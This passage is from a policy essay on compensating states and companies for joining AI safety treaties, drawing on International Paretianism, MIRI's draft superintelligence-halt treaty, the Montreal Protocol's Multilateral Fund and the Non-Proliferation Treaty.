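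Access to public computing power would mainly help small developers. SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California, though building it depends on state funding. A developer with its own data centres would gain almost nothing from it. A small developer that has to spend $300,000 on safety tests would be fully compensated by 100,000 hours on chips that rent for $3 an hour, provided it could use them. Companies would also find it hard to inflate their claims, because they would receive computing time for a specific purpose rather than money they could keep. But if the cluster opens two years after the testing duty begins, the companies that needed it most may have closed. Companies admitted early may then keep their share unless everyone has to reapply each year.

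## Agreements that states must be willing to join

A parliament can pass the 90-day rule, charge every non-user $34 and pay the developer, even if some non-users object. But if a treaty would benefit the world as a whole and leave one state worse off, that state can refuse to sign, and no authority can tax the states that gain to compensate it. A Pareto improvement is therefore much closer to a practical requirement between countries than within one, where it is one standard among several.

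Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, uses the example of a state whose factories pollute its neighbour to illustrate the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that cleaner factories would cost the polluting state $10 billion and bring it $4 billion in benefits, while the neighbour would gain $11 billion. Together the states would be $5 billion better off, but the polluter would lose $6 billion, so it won't agree unless the neighbour pays it at least that much. A payment of $8 billion would leave both better off.

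Such deals get harder as more states take part. Guzman notes that 23 states negotiated the first general trade agreement after the Second World War, and that its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), had 153 members when he wrote. That increase raises the number of pairs of states that might need to strike a deal from 253 to 11,628.

One critic thinks international law relies too heavily on consent, which gives every state a veto even over changes that would do far more good than harm. The European Union now takes many decisions by majority vote for this reason. But few other groups of states trust each other that much, and a state can often ignore a rule that others impose on it, because there is no world police force. AI treaties will therefore probably need the consent of the states they bind, or at least of the powerful ones.

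Consent protects only the states that take part. Guzman points out that the oil exporters in OPEC all agree to its practices and gain from them, while most other countries lose. Two countries that lead in AI could similarly agree on terms that suit them both and harm everyone else.

### International Paretianism

In *International Paretianism*, the law professors Posner and Weisbach (2013) defend the requirement that a treaty make every state that joins it better off, by that state's own judgement. They wanted climate negotiators to stop trying to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth through a climate treaty.

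They use the requirement to judge whether states will sign a treaty, not whether the treaty is fair. They compare it to designing a tax. A government could ask people to report their incomes and pay what they owe, without ever checking. That would be ideal if everyone were honest, but many people would hide their income, so a tax with audits is the better policy in practice.

Posner and Weisbach give historical evidence for this. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as extradition, taxation and trade, and each government signs because it gets something in return. Most international bodies either give states a veto or let them opt out. Posner and Weisbach argue that even human rights treaties fit this pattern. Liberal democracies mostly had to change little, while authoritarian states signed because of bribes or threats and then largely ignored the treaties.

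The requirement leaves open how states should divide the gains. Suppose the public in India would reject any climate treaty that didn't give India a large share. Other countries can give India that share and still benefit if it is smaller than the treaty's total gain, but if it is larger, there will be no treaty. Posner and Weisbach think the United States would refuse to spend $150 billion for $50 billion of climate benefits, just as it would refuse to give India $100 billion for nothing.

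They admit that self-interested states may also fight over every dollar of the gain, which would leave no room for fairness. They tentatively answer that voters might punish a leader for a treaty that makes them worse off, but not for one that makes them better off by less than it could have. If so, leaders have some freedom to be generous.

### Paying the state that causes the danger

A state that causes a problem often has the most to lose from solving it, so requiring that every state be willing to join an agreement can mean that the victims have to pay the state that harms them. Suppose an AI treaty would cost the leading AI state $80 billion in lost business and give it $50 billion of safety, while the rest of the world would get $100 billion of safety. The leading state would have a net loss of $30 billion, and other countries would have to pay it at least that much to stop endangering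 them. Under the polluter-pays principle, or Bostrom and colleagues' principle of compensating people for risk, any payment would go from the leading state to the other countries.

Posner and Weisbach accept this consequence. Bernstein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice*, quotes their earlier book as saying that side payments "may go from poor to rich, at least in part". She argues that states should offer each other only terms they can justify by a conception of justice that all of them could endorse, because a climate treaty will affect the survival and security of whole nations. She also thinks states would be more likely to accept such terms.

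That last claim is hard to test, but it points to a weakness. If rich states refuse any treaty that requires a sacrifice from them, and poor states insist on that sacrifice, no treaty can satisfy both. Fairness then affects whether a treaty is feasible, so negotiators can't set it aside. Posner and Weisbach would reply that encouraging poor states to insist on justice makes this deadlock more likely.

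*No Justice in Climate Policy?* (Bernstein 2016) examines a middle position held by the philosopher John Broome. Broome thinks people who emit greenhouse gases wrong those they harm. But he doubts moral appeals will stop them, so he proposes "efficiency without sacrifice". Governments would put a price on carbon and compensate everyone who lost, including the owners of coal, oil and gas. The carbon revenue wouldn't cover this, so a World Climate Bank would borrow the rest. Later generations, who would suffer less climate damage, would in effect repay the debt.

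AI companies and chipmakers could also receive compensation funded by borrowing. However, a treaty that delays powerful AI may also delay economic growth, which would make the debt harder to repay. The case for borrowing is stronger if the treaty prevents a catastrophe, since the people who repay the debt might otherwise not be alive.

### A government's gain and its people's gain

A treaty can leave every government better off and still harm millions of people. Suppose a government signs an AI treaty in exchange for surveillance technology that it values at $5 billion, while the treaty's restrictions cost its citizens $20 billion. The treaty satisfies International Paretianism but would fail a Pareto test applied to individuals. Conversely, a government with close ties to AI companies may refuse a treaty that would make nearly all its citizens safer.

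Posner and Weisbach recognised this in 2013 and gave it as a reason not to treat their requirement as even a weak ethical principle. In 2021 Weisbach went further and called the word "Paretianism" a mistake, because what a nation would agree to doesn't clearly correspond to what makes its people better off. Guzman thinks the international system has little choice but to let governments speak for their populations, unless it examines how each government works. An appraiser has more freedom than a diplomat, and should check both whether governments would sign a treaty and how it would affect the people they represent.

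### Why a state that gains may still stay out

A state may refuse to join a treaty that would make it better off. Suppose a state gets nothing without a treaty, $12 billion if it joins along with everyone else, and $20 billion if it stays out while the others join. The treaty meets the requirement that it not leave the state worse off than having no treaty. But the state would gain $8 billion more by staying out, so it won't join unless somebody pays it more than that.

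In a simple model, each of 11 identical states can limit its AI development at a cost to itself of $10 billion. Each state that does so gives every state, including itself, a safety benefit worth $2 billion. The table shows the result for one state in billions of dollars.

| Other states that limit AI | This state limits AI too | This state doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 |

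Each state is $8 billion better off if it doesn't limit its own development, whatever the others do. Two developers in a race face the same problem, except that no legislature can fine the states that refuse. Broome, in a passage Bernstein quotes, describes climate change the same way: every nation would gain if all cut emissions, but none gains by cutting its own.

The other ten states could afford to pay one holdout to join. When the eleventh state joins, each of the ten gains $2 billion, or $20 billion in all. If each contributes $0.9 billion, the holdout receives $9 billion and ends up with $21 billion, while the others have $11.1 billion each instead of $10 billion. But every state would rather be the one paid. Giving each of the 11 more than $20 billion would take over $220 billion, and the treaty produces only $132 billion.

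One solution is for the treaty to take effect only if all 11 states join. A state that refuses then gets nothing instead of $20 billion, so it should sign. But the other ten would still gain $10 billion each by going ahead without it, and the holdout may expect them to. A penalty of more than $8 billion for staying out, such as a trade ban, also works if the members are willing to impose it.

Bernstein points out that Posner and Weisbach say in their book that countries have an obligation to join a climate agreement and not to free-ride. That may well be right, but it is odd to rely on such an obligation in a theory based on states following their own interests.

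### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. A team there has drafted a complete treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states would then join. The halt to superintelligence development could last for decades.

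The main limits apply to training, the computation that creates a model. The draft bans any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable in general or help people evade the limits.

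To enforce the limits, members would have to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. A company with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

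The treaty would still burden many people. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. The draft includes no fund to compensate companies that lose out, though its commentary mentions that the US government could take control of chips by paying for them under the Takings Clause.

Under the draft, states that join could own large groups of AI chips and buy more from each other, but they would refuse sales to outsiders by default. In a later post on states that might stay out, MIRI suggests offering access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical help, and cost-sharing for poorer members. It also proposes penalties for outsiders, including bans on importing their AI services and limits on the raw materials they can buy.

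The draft also allows the use of force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. This applies to non-members too, and any unauthorised project above the training limits would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

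### Does signing under threat count as a gain?

Penalties can bring in both states that would benefit from a treaty but would rather let others bear the cost, and states that the treaty makes worse off. The table compares a state that fears superintelligence with one that thinks the danger is exaggerated, using invented figures in billions of dollars.

| | State that fears superintelligence | State that doubts the danger |
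|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Joins | 12 | −3 |
| Stays out without a penalty | 20 | 4 |
| Stays out and pays a $15bn penalty | 5 | −11 |

With the penalty, both states sign. The first is $12 billion better off than it would be without a treaty, so the penalty only stops it from free-riding. The second is $3 billion worse off than it would be without a treaty, but signs to avoid losing $11 billion. The right baseline for judging these effects has neither the treaty nor the threat of a penalty. If the appraiser instead compares joining with staying out under the penalty, both states seem to gain.

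Developing countries may already have joined a trade agreement that left them worse off. In the 1990s, rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright, which most developing countries opposed. The rich countries made an agreement called TRIPs a condition of joining the new WTO. Guzman describes one view in which developing countries accepted TRIPs in return for better access to rich markets, and everyone gained. In the other view he describes, the WTO replaced the old trading system, so developing countries could not stay in it, and their signing shows only that exclusion would have been worse.

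Posner and Weisbach treat their requirement as met when authoritarian states signed human rights treaties under threat. That makes sense if the aim is to predict which states will sign. But it means that meeting the requirement is not evidence that a treaty left its members better off than they would have been without it.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's agreement to a treaty is void if it was obtained by an unlawful threat of force, but the convention has no such rule for economic pressure. A treaty could therefore be legally valid even if sanctions had pushed some members into signing at a loss.

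In the example, members could turn the doubtful state's loss into a gain by paying it a little more than $3 billion. Without the penalty, they would have to pay more than $7 billion to bring it in. A coalition that uses penalties but also covers each member's losses can still claim that every member is better off than it would be without a treaty.

### The case for the threats

Scher and colleagues argue that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so a treaty that nearly all states obey isn't enough. They cite estimates that put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths among eight billion people. If the estimate is even roughly right, stopping a government from building superintelligence takes away nothing it had a right to. Scher and colleagues call this self-defence, though many international lawyers doubt that self-defence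 covers attacks to prevent a danger that is still distant.

They also think states would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence might attack at once. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says inspections and a way to settle disputes would give such a government alternatives to war. Writing the threat into the treaty also makes it possible to limit the use of force. The draft requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, forbids annexing territory, and obliges the attacker to say publicly what would end the operation.

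This argument best justifies the threat of force against a project that really could produce superintelligence. It is weaker for penalties on a small country that has no such project and doesn't want to join. MIRI replies that even harmless outsiders need costly monitoring and could shelter researchers who want to escape the limits. That might justify asking the country to allow inspections or help pay for them, but hardly a ban on its AI exports.

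The draft also gives the United States and China much power over everyone else. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which can find that an attack broke the rules. The council acts only by consensus, so either of them could apparently block a finding against itself. The council can also amend the treaty without the approval of the treaty's other members. A state that gains from the treaty when it signs could lose from a later version, and would have to give up its chips to leave. Requiring a majority of the other members to approve amendments would make their original consent worth more.

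None of this matters unless the two leading powers want the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with hotlines and information exchanges.

### How the ozone treaty paid for consent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a treaty that paid states to accept limits. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in fridges and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. According to Posner and Weisbach, the United States had already concluded that it would gain by cutting CFCs even if no other state did. In the 11-state example, by contrast, a state that acted alone lost $8 billion.

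China and India had less to gain from an early phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals and at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both had joined by 1992.

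The Fund spent roughly $4 billion in its first three decades. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The money was only part of the explanation. Companies found affordable substitutes, developing countries had about ten extra years to comply, and the treaty penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in CFCs with them. But because the Fund covered the cost of switching, a poor country that joined could avoid the penalty and also end up better off than if there had been no treaty.

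The Fund's method would suit AI in some ways. The Fund pays for changing equipment, not for hoped-for profits, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. But the sums would have to be much larger. In the invented example, a single 90-day wait cost one developer $6 billion, more than the Fund spent in 30 years.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. When factories in eastern China illegally produced a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists traced the gas from measurements in South Korea and Japan. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, though a very large data centre is hard to hide.

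### What the nuclear bargain promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, contains less definite promises. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology and committed members to help each other develop it. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

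The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. That record is fairly good for nuclear weapons, but a similar one for superintelligence would be a disaster if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

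It is hard to tell how much the promise of civil nuclear help persuaded states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many did not want nuclear weapons and others relied on American military protection. The treaty set no sum for the help, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance programme depends on voluntary contributions of a little under €100 million a year. Many states also complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their promise to disarm. A state considering an AI treaty would be wise to ask that the promises made to it include specific amounts and dates.

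Helping states with civil technology can also spread the danger that a treaty is supposed to contain. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. Some of them may have asked for the assistance because they already wanted a bomb, so the finding doesn't prove that the assistance caused the programmes. But it does suggest that a dangerous technology is a poor thing to offer in exchange for a promise not to misuse it.

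### Sharing the benefits of AI

Several governments and companies have proposed sharing AI's benefits with countries that don't build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. A country could share what developers need to build AI, such as chips, data and skilled people. It could share access to finished models. Or it could share money, such as part of its AI companies' profits or part of the tax on them.

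Some supporters of these proposals want to reduce poverty, some want poorer countries to have more control over the technology they use, and some want allies or compliance with safety rules. Compensation that achieves one aim can fail at another. For example, free access to an American medical model might save many lives in a poor country but still leave that country dependent on the United States.

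For a safety treaty, the main difficulty is that the benefits that are safest to share are often the easiest to take back.

| What the giver shares | Can the giver take it back? | Could it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Money already paid into a joint fund | No | Very little |
| Use of a model on the giver's computers | Yes, immediately | Some, if users get round the safeguards |
| Chips in a monitored facility abroad | Only with difficulty | Some, if monitoring fails |
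| A full copy of a model | No | Yes, permanently |

A country that has its own copy of a model can remove the safeguards, and a thief can steal the copy. Providing access through the giver's computers avoids these risks, but it is a weak promise because access can end. If a government had given up its own AI programme in return for access to the two models Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026, it would have had no replacement. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. Threatening to withdraw something a country depends on works much like threatening any other penalty.

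The risk of spreading dangerous capability can easily outweigh the benefits of sharing an advanced model. Suppose that giving ten countries full copies would be worth $2 billion to each, or $20 billion in all. If each expected death counts as a $10 million loss, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people counts as an $80 billion loss. Sharing the model would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the chance of that disaster by more than one in four million. Sharing would have a further benefit if it persuaded a state to stop a dangerous project, but other compensation might persuade it just as well.

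Those other payments can come from outside AI. A state that needs more than $8 billion to join could receive money, vaccines or power stations. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help such as basic digital infrastructure, which many poor countries need before they can make much use of AI. They also warn that some sharing may be unnecessary, since companies already sell their models in most countries. Offering a state something it would get without the treaty gives it no reason to join.

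A promise to share the wealth from superintelligence is worth little under a treaty that halts superintelligence for decades. Without a halt, the promise may not be credible, because a country that controlled superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to make it share. Members would do better to pay from present income into a fund that donors and recipients run together. The fund could release money as inspectors confirm that each state is complying with the limits, and reserve some for the workers and small companies that bear the cost, so that their governments don't keep it all.
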